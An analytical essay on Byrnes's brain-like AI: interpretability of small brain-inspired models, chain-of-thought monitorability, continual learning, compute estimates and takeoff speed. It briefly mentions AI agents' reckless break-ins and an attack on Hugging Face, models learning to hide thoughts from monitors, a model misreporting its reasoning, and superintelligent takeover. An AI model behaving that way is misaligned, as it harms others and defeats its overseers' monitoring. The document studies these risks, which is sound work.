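If engineers built a brain-like AI as Byrnes describes, its reward function, thought assessors and world model would each have a clear job. Engineers could record the reward at every moment and read the code that produced it. They also know the arithmetic of every layer in a language model, but no layer is designed to hold the model's goals, and any goals it has are somewhere in the same parameters as its knowledge of grammar and geography.

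Engineers would therefore have a better idea of what the parts of a brain-like AI are for, even if Eth is right that it would be messier in other ways. But this advantage is limited. Suppose the sympathetic AI that delivers hot meals thinks of putting opiates in the soup. Its engineers would see the predicted reward jump, but they wouldn't see what the plan was, because it would be a pattern of activity in a world model that the AI had built from its own unlabelled concepts. An alarm for sudden jumps would also go off for harmless ideas, such as a better recipe.

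By the time engineers could build a brain-like AI, they would understand its learning algorithm much better than anyone does now. According to Byrnes, the cortex has about 100 million repeating units with six or so layers each, and there are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. Somebody will have to settle that question first. But understanding how a system learns isn't enough to know what it has learned, as is already the case with language models.

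### Thirty neurons

Even a full map of the connections might not make the learned part readable. The stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters has only thirty or so neurons, yet in 1980 the neuroscientist Allen Selverston asked whether such circuits could be understood at all. Matthew Cobb's book *The Idea of the Brain*, which Byrnes quotes in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, reports that matters have only become more complicated since. The same neuron can behave very differently in two animals, and a cell's composition and function change over time. A wiring diagram shows which cells are connected, but not what each cell is currently doing with the signals it gets.

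Cobb has a similar story about fruit flies. In 2017 researchers published a map of a circuit that detects motion, including which connections excite a cell and which inhibit it. Biologists had argued for half a century over two models of how such circuits work, one based on a weevil and the other on a rabbit, and even this map didn't show which was correct. (Byrnes says he hasn't checked Cobb's references.)

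An artificial brain would be much easier to study than a lobster, because engineers could record every unit, rerun the same moment a thousand times and delete any part. But they can already do all this with language models, and they still can't fully explain them.

Byrnes's one-line substitute for the lobster's circuit is enough to produce the rhythm, but it doesn't help anyone find out what a trained AI has learned about people.

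### A planner that doesn't always plan

No brain-like general AI exists to examine, but in 2025 researchers published several small systems that borrow ideas from the brain. One of them, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), has a slow "high-level" module meant for abstract planning and a fast "low-level" module meant for detailed work. The design follows the idea that slower regions of the cortex guide faster ones. HRM has 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 examples for each kind of task. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) reports a score of 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids shown before and after a change. That was better than some much larger language models of the time, though the best language models have since scored far higher.

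ARC Prize, which runs the puzzles, tested HRM on a hidden set. HRM scored 32 per cent there and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 (*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, 2025). The testers then replaced its two modules with a same-sized ordinary transformer, the type of network used in most language models, and the result was within about five percentage points of HRM's score. Feeding each answer back in for revision contributed much more to performance, since raising the number of passes from one to eight doubled the score. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced both modules with a single network of 7 million parameters, which scored 45 per cent on the first set and 8 per cent on the second.

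The modules' names also turned out to be poor guides to what they do. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) interfered with the modules while HRM was working. In the version trained on Sudoku, the developing solution was in the high-level module. Freezing that module early on lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing the low-level module barely changed it. In the version trained on mazes, the half-finished route was mostly in the low-level module. Replacing that module's state with one from a different maze reduced the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 points, while replacing the high-level state made little difference until the last step. Rodrigues and Kang still think the division is useful, because it gives investigators two states to test separately.

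The label "reward function" in a brain-like AI should be more accurate than the labels on HRM's modules, because engineers would specify what the reward function does. HRM's engineers only set up two similar modules and hoped that training would turn one of them into a planner. Byrnes's world model would be more like HRM's modules, because its contents would come from learning.

### Readable but unused

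HRM is also a good test of whether people can understand what a system has learned, because several teams have studied its internal workings. Wang and colleagues said that identifying its algorithm was beyond the scope of their work, but they visualized its intermediate answers. On Sudoku, it seemed to try one possibility, reach a dead end and go back.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, followed individual puzzles and came to a different conclusion. The error typically stayed high for many passes and then dropped to zero almost at once. Sometimes the network got stuck on a wrong answer. They call this "guessing". Averaging over many puzzles makes the sudden drops look like smooth improvement, which is easy to mistake for steady reasoning.

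Rodrigues and Kang used probes, which are simple programs trained to find a particular piece of information in a network's activity. Their probes could tell with nearly 90 per cent accuracy whether a square broke the rules of Sudoku. But when they erased the pattern that a probe relied on, HRM did no worse than when they erased a random one, so it apparently wasn't using the information in the form the probe had found.

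They also tried a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. On Sudoku, removing the 50 strongest features lowered accuracy by 3.63 points and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In Byrnes's tentative plan to give an AI sympathy, engineers look inside the AI and label its concepts of human emotion. They might find a pattern that reliably appears when someone in a video is sad, but be wrong to think the pattern affects the AI's decisions.

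Predicting HRM's behaviour is no easier. Ren and Liu found that it solved 55 per cent of a set of extremely hard Sudokus but could fail on a puzzle with a single empty square, which nobody would expect of a person. It seems that HRM had trained only on hard puzzles and so never learned to leave a correct answer unchanged. When Ren and Liu added easier versions to the training, the failures on simple puzzles disappeared, and with further changes the score on the hard set rose to 96.9 per cent. Their explanation was good enough to fix the problem, which most attempts to interpret a network don't achieve. But HRM is tiny and only fills in grids, and an AI that ran a business would have far more ways to behave unexpectedly.

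Language models surprise their makers too. Anthropic's tests before release missed the recklessness behind the break-ins of 2026.

### A connection for currencies

Dragon Hatchling is a language model whose design is closer to biology. It consists of neuron-like units, and the connection between two units strengthens when activity in one follows activity in the other. In *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues built versions with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and found that they did about as well on language and translation as models of the same size based on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

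"The Dragon Hatchling" describes its model as inherently interpretable, partly because few of the model's units are active at any moment. In a version trained on proceedings of the European Parliament, the researchers found a single connection that strengthened when a currency came up, whether the text said "British Pound" or "livre sterling". They measured its strength on 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about other European politics. When one sentence is picked at random from each group, the connection is stronger for the currency sentence well over 90 per cent of the time.

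That is encouraging, but the researchers found the connection by searching for one that would separate such sentences, and they give only a few examples. The test shows that the connection tracks currencies, but after the experience with HRM, we would also want to know whether the model translates currencies any worse without it.

Researchers have run that kind of test on ordinary language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model began to output claims that it was the bridge. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced longer chains of features, but their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Interpreting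 language models is slow and incomplete, but it has worked on systems much larger than any Dragon Hatchling whose internals anyone has described.

Kosowski and colleagues are more original about prediction. They point out that someone who knows what a model is doing now can't necessarily predict what it will do after running alone for a week. Physicists can predict how a gas will behave without following each molecule, because there are so many molecules and they are all alike. The researchers hope that a large enough network of uniform units will be predictable in a similar way, so that they could use short tests on small versions to predict how big ones will behave over long periods. This would be very valuable, but so far it is a goal, supported by some mathematics about the design.

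Later versions score better, but that doesn't make them easier to understand. Pathway, the company behind the model, reports that an internal version, which differs from the published code, scored 97.4 per cent on extreme Sudokus. A 2026 successor with 150 million parameters scored 29.4 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and Pathway says an outside evaluation reproduced the result. The evaluators checked the system's answers but not how it produced them.

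### A world made of sprites

AXIOM is the most readable of these systems. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025) based it on active inference, a theory in which brains keep a model of the world and act partly to improve it. It has no neural network. One component sorts the pixels on a screen into objects, another sorts the objects into types, a third learns a set of simple movements such as falling and bouncing, and a fourth learns which combinations of objects and actions lead to rewards.

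It played ten simple video games for 10,000 steps each, using 0.3 million to 1.6 million parameters. By average score, it beat two leading game-playing systems on six games, tied with the better one on two, and did worse than both on Cross and Drive. On Hunt, it scored 206, while the other systems scored 4 and 6.

The researchers could draw AXIOM's predictions for the next 32 steps as coloured shapes moving across the screen. They could also plot where it predicted rewards or punishments. One plot has a red patch at the bottom of the screen, where the player loses points by missing the ball. People know what each part of AXIOM is for, can read what it has learned and can see what it predicts will follow from its next moves.

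AXIOM is readable because its designers decided in advance that the world consists of objects with a position, a colour and a shape. This is true of its test games, which the team built for it from single-coloured figures. A company manager has to think about debt, loyalty and professional disgrace, and nobody knows how to list such concepts in advance. The designers name this reliance on preset assumptions as AXIOM's main limitation and want future versions to discover their own. If those versions succeed, they may be less readable, because people will not have chosen the concepts.

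### Reasoning in words

People can often follow what a language model is doing without examining its internals, because current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. METR's investigators used such text to work out what OpenAI's agents were trying to achieve when they attacked Hugging Face.

One reason to think the text is informative is that a transformer can do only a limited number of calculation steps before it produces the next word. To get through a longer problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as people do with long division. A dangerous plan that needed many steps might therefore have to appear in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several rival companies and research institutes, makes this argument and calls the situation "a new and fragile opportunity". Heavier training by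 reward might turn the text into a private shorthand, penalties for bad-looking thoughts might teach a model to keep them out of the text, and new designs might not need text at all. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

Even readable text can be wrong about how a model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

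HRM and the later versions of Dragon Hatchling don't write out their reasoning, and their makers regard this as progress. Wang and colleagues call written reasoning "a crutch, not a satisfactory solution", and note that the brain sustains long chains of thought without constantly translating them into language. TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT* (2026) treats the lack of long written reasoning as a selling point, since every extra word costs money. But it is a loss for anyone who has to check the system, because unwritten reasoning, according to Rodrigues and Kang, removes the "most accessible audit trail".

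A brain-like AI would presumably think without words much of the time, as people do. Engineers could ask it what it was thinking, but in Byrnes's account it would say what it expected to turn out well, as with all its actions, so the honesty of its answers would depend on its motives. A language model's written reasoning steps are better evidence of its thinking to the extent that it needs them to do the task.

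Language models could lose the advantage of reasoning in steps that people can read. Rodrigues and Kang describe experiments in which researchers feed a language model's internal state back into it in place of written steps. If companies adopt that method because it is cheaper, the reasoning of language models will be hard to read too, as it would be for brain-like AI.

### A test that goes out of date

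Every test so far relies on the system staying the same between testing and use. That is roughly true of a language model, because its network stays fixed after release, but it wouldn't be true of a brain-like AI that kept learning. Machine learning students are taught never to mix training with testing. The computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos, as Transformer reports, that a model that learns after release breaks this rule, so "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore".

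Suppose the meal company tests its AI thoroughly and then installs 1,000 copies in different towns, where each learns from its own customers. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of learning something that would make it fail the test, its chance of still passing after a year is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69 per cent. About 300 of the copies would by then fail. These figures are invented and the real daily chance could be far smaller, but it would have to be very small for all 1,000 copies to still pass after a year.

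A language model's network is fixed, which limits it but also protects it. If the network changed with every conversation, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones might make it forget its original training. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, sees another problem with designs that run several learning systems side by side, as the brain does. "When something goes wrong, you don't really know who's making the mistakes," he told Transformer.

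Language-model companies are working on continual learning too. Google's Titans design keeps the main network fixed and adds a small memory module that adjusts itself when it encounters something surprising. A later Google model, HOPE, has fast layers that change immediately and slow layers that stay stable. Liu thinks such work mostly makes models forget a little less. If it succeeds, though, tests of a language model will also go out of date as the model keeps learning.

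Changes in an AI system are less worrying when people can see them. AXIOM's designers altered the colours of the objects halfway through one of its games. AXIOM treated them as new kinds of object and had to relearn how they moved, so its score dipped. The designers could fix this only because they could read its world model. They knew where it stored object types, so they made it identify objects by shape instead, and the score recovered.

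A company with an unreadable brain-like AI could freeze it after testing, but the AI could then no longer learn a business over several years. The company could instead let the AI learn by day and test a copy every night, but this would catch a harmful change only if one of the tests happened to cover it.

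## How much computing power and data would it need?

Testing a copy of an AI every night is practical only if each copy needs little computing power. Byrnes guesses that a single graphics chip made for video games could train a brain-like AI from scratch to human level and then run it at human speed. If his guess is too low by a factor of 50,000, training would take about as much arithmetic as training the largest language models of 2026.

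### A lifetime of arithmetic

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the answer. The one he trusts most starts from what neurons do. If the brain has 100 trillion synapses, each passes on one signal a second, and a computer needs ten operations to imitate each signal, the computer must perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Nobody knows these inputs well, and Carlsmith finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He thinks there is a less than 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

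Those figures are for running a mind that already exists. We can estimate the computation needed to train one by treating a human life as a training run. Someone who is almost 32 has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so on Carlsmith's central figure their brain has done the equivalent of 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations. The ends of his range give 10²² and 10²⁶.

Companies already train language models with far more than 10²⁴ operations. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the field, was for xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 of these lifetimes. Michael Parekh's *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (2026) reports that the New York Times puts GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, or nearly 1,000 lifetimes. But Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*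 (2026). A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the biggest Claude models could still have used more.

If someone knew the brain's algorithms and Carlsmith's central figure were right, the leading companies would have more than enough chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known AI data centre is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia chips that can each do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, it could do a lifetime's arithmetic, about 10²⁴ FLOP, in about eleven minutes. Training would take longer, because a learner has to master some things before others. Smaller organisations could afford the computing power too. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10²³ FLOP cost about $200,000 and would cost $30,000 five years later. At the 2025 price, 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $670,000.

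The lifetime figure leaves out the computation needed to find the algorithm, which would include many failed training runs. It also leaves out evolution. Another reader asked why anyone should base the estimate on one lifetime when evolution needed vastly more computation to produce the brain. The first reader replied that evolution is extremely inefficient, and the second answered that it also had much more data than one life provides. If the genome supplies only learning rules and drives, as Byrnes thinks, engineers who worked those out could skip most of evolution's computation. If it also supplies a lot of knowledge, they would need computing power and data to reproduce that too.

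Some estimates are much higher. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, an earlier post by Byrnes, discusses the computer scientist Tim Dettmers, who estimated that the brain performs 10²¹ operations a second and thought this would keep human-level AI out of reach for the century. A lifetime at that speed comes to 10³⁰ FLOP, about 1,000 times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. But the chips in the largest data centre already add up to about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second on paper, and training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, companies would reach 10³⁰ FLOP in a little over four years. Growth may not stay that fast, and Dettmers called his figure an underestimate, but the figure itself no longer implies that human-level AI is out of reach this century.

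### One gaming chip

Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to need a thousandth of the training compute of the language models of 2022. He has GPT-4 in mind, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his estimate is about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A gaming chip that did 10¹⁴ operations a second would take more than six years to do that much computation, and one that did 10¹⁵ would take about 230 days. Byrnes says that training on one such chip might take "many months", and he thinks researchers would more likely use something like ten H100s. Those would take 23 days at full speed, or about two months at a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed.

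His figure is 50 times lower than the central lifetime estimate, but it falls within the range implied by Carlsmith's estimates. It would be right if the brain did only 2 × 10¹³ operations a second. It could also be right for a faster brain if a machine needed less experience than a person, and Byrnes expects machines to avoid some of the inefficiencies in how people learn.

The guess rests mostly on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in *Foom & Doom 1*. He does argue there that the computing power and data language models need are a poor guide to what a different algorithm would need. In measurements published in 2020, transformers and an older kind of network improved at different rates as researchers gave them more computing power. This is a good reason not to assume that brain-like AI will need as much as language models do, but a new algorithm could also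 need more. In his earlier post he called the question open. He conceded that a couple of the most brain-like image-recognition programs of the time seemed to need a lot of computing power to scale up, though he didn't think this was much evidence either way.

The computing power needed depends largely on how much biological detail an engineer can leave out. Byrnes compares a neuron to a transistor. Engineers need a model with 22 parameters to describe a real transistor's physics, but a computer only needs the transistor to be on or off. However, Beniaguev and colleagues found in 2021 that imitating a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex took an artificial network of five to eight layers. If the brain uses all that complexity, ten operations per signal is far too few. But their result doesn't show that the brain uses it, just as the 22-parameter model doesn't show that a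 computer uses all of a transistor's physics.

Memory may be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes can hold about 64 billion numbers at four bits each, and the brain has more than 1,000 times that many synapses. For Byrnes to be right about the chip, a brain-like AI must manage with far fewer stored numbers than the brain has connections. Carlsmith warns that operations per second often aren't the main limit on brain simulations. For example, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the connection strengths for one simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

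### A wasteful first version

In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the first brain-like AI might need a data centre, even if such an AI could eventually run on a gaming chip. He expects researchers to get a weaker version of the new algorithm working before they find the most efficient one. The weaker version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime to match top human experts, though it would already be better than people at some tasks.

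A thousand lifetimes at the central estimate come to 10²⁷ FLOP, about as much as GPT-6 Astra took to train. A leading company could afford that but a university laboratory could not. Greenblatt therefore expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that can do big parts of AI research. He also thinks developers would combine the new algorithm with imitation of human text to get useful results early, perhaps using as much as 10²⁶ FLOP for the imitation.

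Another reader supports him with an argument from evolution. Suppose the brain depends on 20 innovations. Evolution works by small steps, so each one should have been useful when it appeared. Engineers who had found only some of them might therefore be able to build a general AI, though an "incredibly expensive" one. A third reader compares the brain to a steam engine. Inventors developed the engine through cruder machines that worked, but if someone takes a modern one apart and copies it piece by piece, the copy may do nothing until the last piece is in place.

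Byrnes thinks developers will make the algorithm efficient early, while it still looks unimpressive. He argues that nobody would wait a year for a training run if a few months of programming could make it much shorter. That is reasonable for a small team with a few chips, but a company with a huge data centre could instead use more of its chips and tidy up the program later. Byrnes also doubts that imitation would help, because someone who automatically repeated what another person said would be less likely to notice that they hadn't understood it. Greenblatt replies that people do learn from one another's example, whatever we call it, and that developers only need some way to use the data.

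Greenblatt's point doesn't set a lower limit. If Byrnes is right about the finished algorithm, a version 1,000 times less efficient would need 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as training GPT-4. Many more organisations could afford that now than in 2022. How inefficient the early versions are would affect how much warning people get and whether governments could keep track of the builders.

### Two hundred million words

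People also learn from much less text than language models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which adds up to about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", which is right for a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, but the difference is 50,000-fold for a model trained on ten trillion.

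Patel finds a similar gap in practical skills. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if we count the teenager's 16 years of learning how objects move, Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but AI still can't do complex, open-ended work with one after millions of hours of demonstrations.

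Patel disputes the common reply that evolution trained the brain in advance. He argues that the human genome is too small to store what a large model learns, since it has only about three billion letters, and just 1 or 2 per cent of them code for proteins. He thinks evolution more likely found good learning rules and reward functions. Even if the first trillions of training tokens only made up for evolution, an AI that has already had them still needs huge amounts of practice to learn one more skill, far more than an educated person needs to pick up a new programming language.

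Another reply is that children also learn by seeing, hearing and touching. Patel accepts that the senses might bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people born deaf or blind miss much of this and still have general intelligence. In the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen likewise writes that deaf and blind people often have a normal ability to solve new problems, though they do much worse on language tasks.

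Perhaps the brain learns from less because it is larger. Patel compares its 100 trillion synapses with the roughly five trillion parameters of a leading model. Large language models do need less data than small ones, and researchers have an equation for how much less:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other values to experiments. If developers split a fixed amount of computing power optimally between model size and data, the second term equals b/a times the third. Making the model infinitely large would remove the second term, so the model could reach the same error with less data, by a factor of (1 + b/a)^(1/b). With the original fitted values, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, that factor is about 8.5.

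Patel rounds the reduction in data from greater size to tenfold and concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether". *Scaling hypothesis 2* also finds that size reduces the data needed tenfold, while the gap in data between people and language models is between a thousandfold and a millionfold. The calculation is sound, but it assumes that error in predicting text is a fair measure of learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this error doesn't reflect what a model later learns from reward training. Language models have also been better than people at predicting text since at least 2022. The equation shows how much data it takes to predict text well, which isn't necessarily how much it takes to reason well.

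### When the keys don't look like keys

Earlier in June 2026, Samuel Knoche, a writer on LessWrong, argued in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* that most of this difference comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning about space, motion and other people. An untrained network has to learn all of that as well as how to drive.

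His best evidence is a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who asked people to play a simple video game with ladders, monsters and keys. New players usually guess that ladders are for climbing and that keys open doors. The researchers then hid these cues by drawing objects as plain blocks, adding blocks that did nothing, and texturing the background so that players couldn't tell which surfaces would hold them. People finished the original game in less than two minutes. With the main cues hidden together, they took more than 20 minutes, explored almost at random and often resorted to memorising moves. An AI that learned by curiosity played a smaller version of the game, and hiding most of the cues hardly affected it because it had never used them.

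So prior knowledge explains much of why people learn quickly, at least in games. The experiment doesn't show that the AI learned as efficiently as people once the cues were gone. Even then, people kept some of their assumptions, such as that objects continue to exist when out of sight. AXIOM, the game-playing system with the built-in assumption that the world consists of objects, suggests that machines benefit from prior knowledge too.

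Knoche thinks self-driving cars need so many miles of training data partly because their computers are small. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters. The brain has more than 1,000 times as many synapses. More data can partly make up for a network's small size, and Tesla's customers have driven ten billion miles with the system on.

Knoche also points to AIs that learn quickly by practising in their imagination, much as the child in Byrnes's account runs through a plan before she fetches the biscuit:

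- Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recordings, without ever playing. It built a simulator from the videos and practised inside that. Earlier systems had used 100 times as much data and did worse.
- EfficientZero V2 had the equivalent of two hours' play on each of 26 Atari games and beat the human score on 15 of them. On Private Eye, where a player has to search for a long time before earning anything, it scored 100 points and people scored about 70,000.

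These systems save data by doing more computation with each example. So does a method that trains a model to write new documents based on the ones it already has. With this method, language models got up to 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given, but writing the new documents took extra computation. Knoche concludes that learning from little data isn't evidence that an algorithm needs little computation, and may even be a sign that it needs a lot. He thinks training a general AI will probably take at least 1,000 times more computing power than the best gaming chip can provide, though the finished system might run on one.

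Some methods, however, may save both data and computing power. One team first trained a language model on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns, produced by simple rules that the model had to work out. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, which saved both data and computing power, but by far less than Byrnes's guess requires. In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, Branwen suggests that the brain may be an enormous network that makes very large adjustments as it learns, so that it performs poorly for a long time before finding a solution that works in many situations. Training a network this way might save more of both. This is still a hypothesis, but a discovery of this kind would make Knoche's conclusion wrong.

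### Byrnes's answer

Byrnes replied in the comments under Knoche's post that he had made his low estimate mainly by trying to work out how much computation the brain does, not from how little data people need. Knoche's argument therefore removes one possible reason for believing the estimate but doesn't show that it is wrong.

Byrnes agreed that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours with a self-driving car's years. His own comparison allows for prior knowledge by giving a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books before its 30 hours of driving practice. No existing program would become a good driver this way. If one could, he says, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

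Knoche gives a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with a few ordinary improvements, could learn from about two years of varied driving to drive as well as a person. The model would need over 1,000 times more memory than a Tesla has. He thinks one reason nobody has done this is that the model wouldn't fit in a car. He agrees that some ideas are missing but expects them to resemble existing methods and to need more computing power.

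They also disagree about how to count imagined practice. AlphaZero learned from about 40 million games against itself. Byrnes says that even if it had needed only 100 games to learn the rules and simulated the rest internally, the 40 million would still matter for understanding how it learns. People mostly stop paying attention to their surroundings when they replay a chess game in their heads, so imagined practice takes up time they could have spent learning from the world. A reader suggested that people might run very fast simulations unconsciously, but Byrnes said he didn't find that plausible, and nobody in the exchange had a measurement that could settle the question.

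He conceded that the story of the brain as something like a language model with 100 trillion parameters "hangs together", but he rejects it for other reasons, including how the cortex is wired and the brain's ability to keep learning.

### How wide the range is

The estimates of training compute differ by almost eight powers of ten:

| Estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one chip at 10¹⁵ operations a second |
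|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10²² | 230 days |
| One lifetime, Carlsmith's central figure | 10²⁴ | 32 years |
| One lifetime, top of Carlsmith's plausible range | 10²⁶ | 3,200 years |
| Greenblatt's inefficient first version | 10²⁷ | 32,000 years |
| One lifetime, Dettmers's figure | 10³⁰ | 32 million years |

A reasonable middle guess for an efficient algorithm is 10²⁴, and nothing we know about the brain rules out Byrnes's figure. The first working version would probably need more computing power, perhaps as much as 10²⁷, because engineers can use extra chips before they fully understand what they have built. People learn from a few hundred million words and an ordinary childhood, so that much data can be enough. Early versions might need far more, especially if their builders add imitation to get results sooner.

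Small experiments could narrow the range of estimates before anyone builds a general AI. Researchers could train one brain-like algorithm at several sizes, on tasks much more varied than Sudoku or Atari, and measure how quickly its skill rises with computing power and data. They could also try Byrnes's driving test in simulation, where a large network wouldn't have to fit in a car. If the network learned to drive after 30 hours, the computing power used to train it would be better evidence of what human-like learning requires than any count of synapses. Neuroscientists could help by finding out how simple an artificial neuron can be before a network of them stops learning what the real circuit learns. Publishing such results would be risky, because an experiment showing that brain-like learning needs little computing power would also show other people how to do it.

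## Would it arrive gradually or suddenly?

Byrnes thinks brain-like AI will go from looking irrelevant to being superintelligent in at most two years. This might even happen in a single training run, perhaps within a week. Greenblatt expects it to take more like six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. A few years, unlike a week, would give people time to study weak versions, make mistakes with them and pass laws.

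### Useless until it is nearly finished

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects brain-like AI to need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from clearly relevant to superintelligent. A team of fifteen could do 30 person-years of work in two years. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, allows millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes counts brain-like AI as clearly relevant once it, for example, helps with AI research, opens up a big new market or strikes people as intelligent. Until then, he expects it to resemble probabilistic programming, a branch of AI that beats a few benchmarks and has some enthusiasts but that most people ignore.

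Byrnes bases this on how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model reaches human-level skill early because it starts by imitating human text, and he thinks it slows down when it runs out of human knowledge to imitate. A brain-like AI has to work things out for itself. AlphaZero, which began with random moves, needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player but very little more to surpass every human player. Byrnes also mentions Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without a grammatical language to copy. An AI that could do that wouldn't have to stop at what people already know. He thinks any flaw that kept such an AI from superintelligence would also have kept it from using language or doing serious intellectual work, so it would never have become relevant.

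Language models make it harder for a new kind of AI to become relevant, because it has to do something they can't. They can do much more now than when Byrnes wrote this in 2025, so a brain-like AI could improve for even longer without attracting attention. But this also makes his figure of two years less striking than it sounds, because starting the count later makes the period shorter.

He doubts that anyone will put the AI to use before it is superintelligent, even inside the company that builds it. A project that needs few chips doesn't need customers to pay for them, and an engineer who could prepare the current version for release could spend the same time making it much better. Nor does he think that the AI has to improve itself. He explains this with a formula from Bostrom:

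rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

People who expect language models to take off suddenly tend to think that AI will be hard to improve (high recalcitrance) but that AIs will put enormous effort into improving it (high optimisation power). Byrnes thinks that brain-like AI will be easy to improve, so a small human team will be enough for a sudden takeoff. In his view, self-improvement would only shorten the last part of an already short takeoff.

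He sees "plenty of room at the top" for AI to exceed human ability. Engineers could give the AI more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious and less interested in gossip, and let copies of it merge what they have learned. It would still have to study unfamiliar subjects. It might need a day of reading to answer a question about cryptocurrency, for example, but at its speed that would amount to months or years of study.

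Developers could choose to go slowly. Byrnes thinks this would work only if one group was far ahead, kept its algorithm secret and used up its lead on testing. Even then, he expects the slowdown to gain months at best.

### What could hold it back

Byrnes argues that anyone who expects a gradual arrival has to explain what would stop a brain-like AI that can already do impressive things from becoming superintelligent, despite hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of anything that would. If researchers got stuck, they could look for the brain's tricks in the 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

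Greenblatt suggests that inefficiency could make the arrival gradual. He expects the first useful version to be 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. While researchers worked to close that gap, they would be limited by how many chips they could get and eventually by how many the world could make. He also doesn't accept that a simple idea can be developed quickly. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but it took many years of research to get from that core to today's systems, and he thinks the brain looks far more complicated than a language model.

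He also expects developers to combine early versions with language models, so that the new algorithm would speed up existing progress instead of starting from nothing. Byrnes answers that if the combination is no better than a language model, the period in his forecast hasn't started, and if it is better, he thinks the developers are almost finished. This protects his forecast but doesn't explain why a combination, which companies have good reason to try, couldn't be somewhat better than a language model for several years.

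Language models might even discover the new algorithm. In 2025 Byrnes expected them to remain research aids, like search engines. He has said he wouldn't much mind being wrong about this, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery. But if language models could make that discovery, the world would look less like the unprepared one he describes.

Byrnes doesn't think a few extra years would necessarily protect anyone. If mediocre general AIs spread through the economy for five years before a superintelligence arrived, the superintelligence could still outbid or crush them. He argues that adding more intermediate steps wouldn't help, because at least one would be large enough to give an AI overwhelming power.

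### What happened in Go

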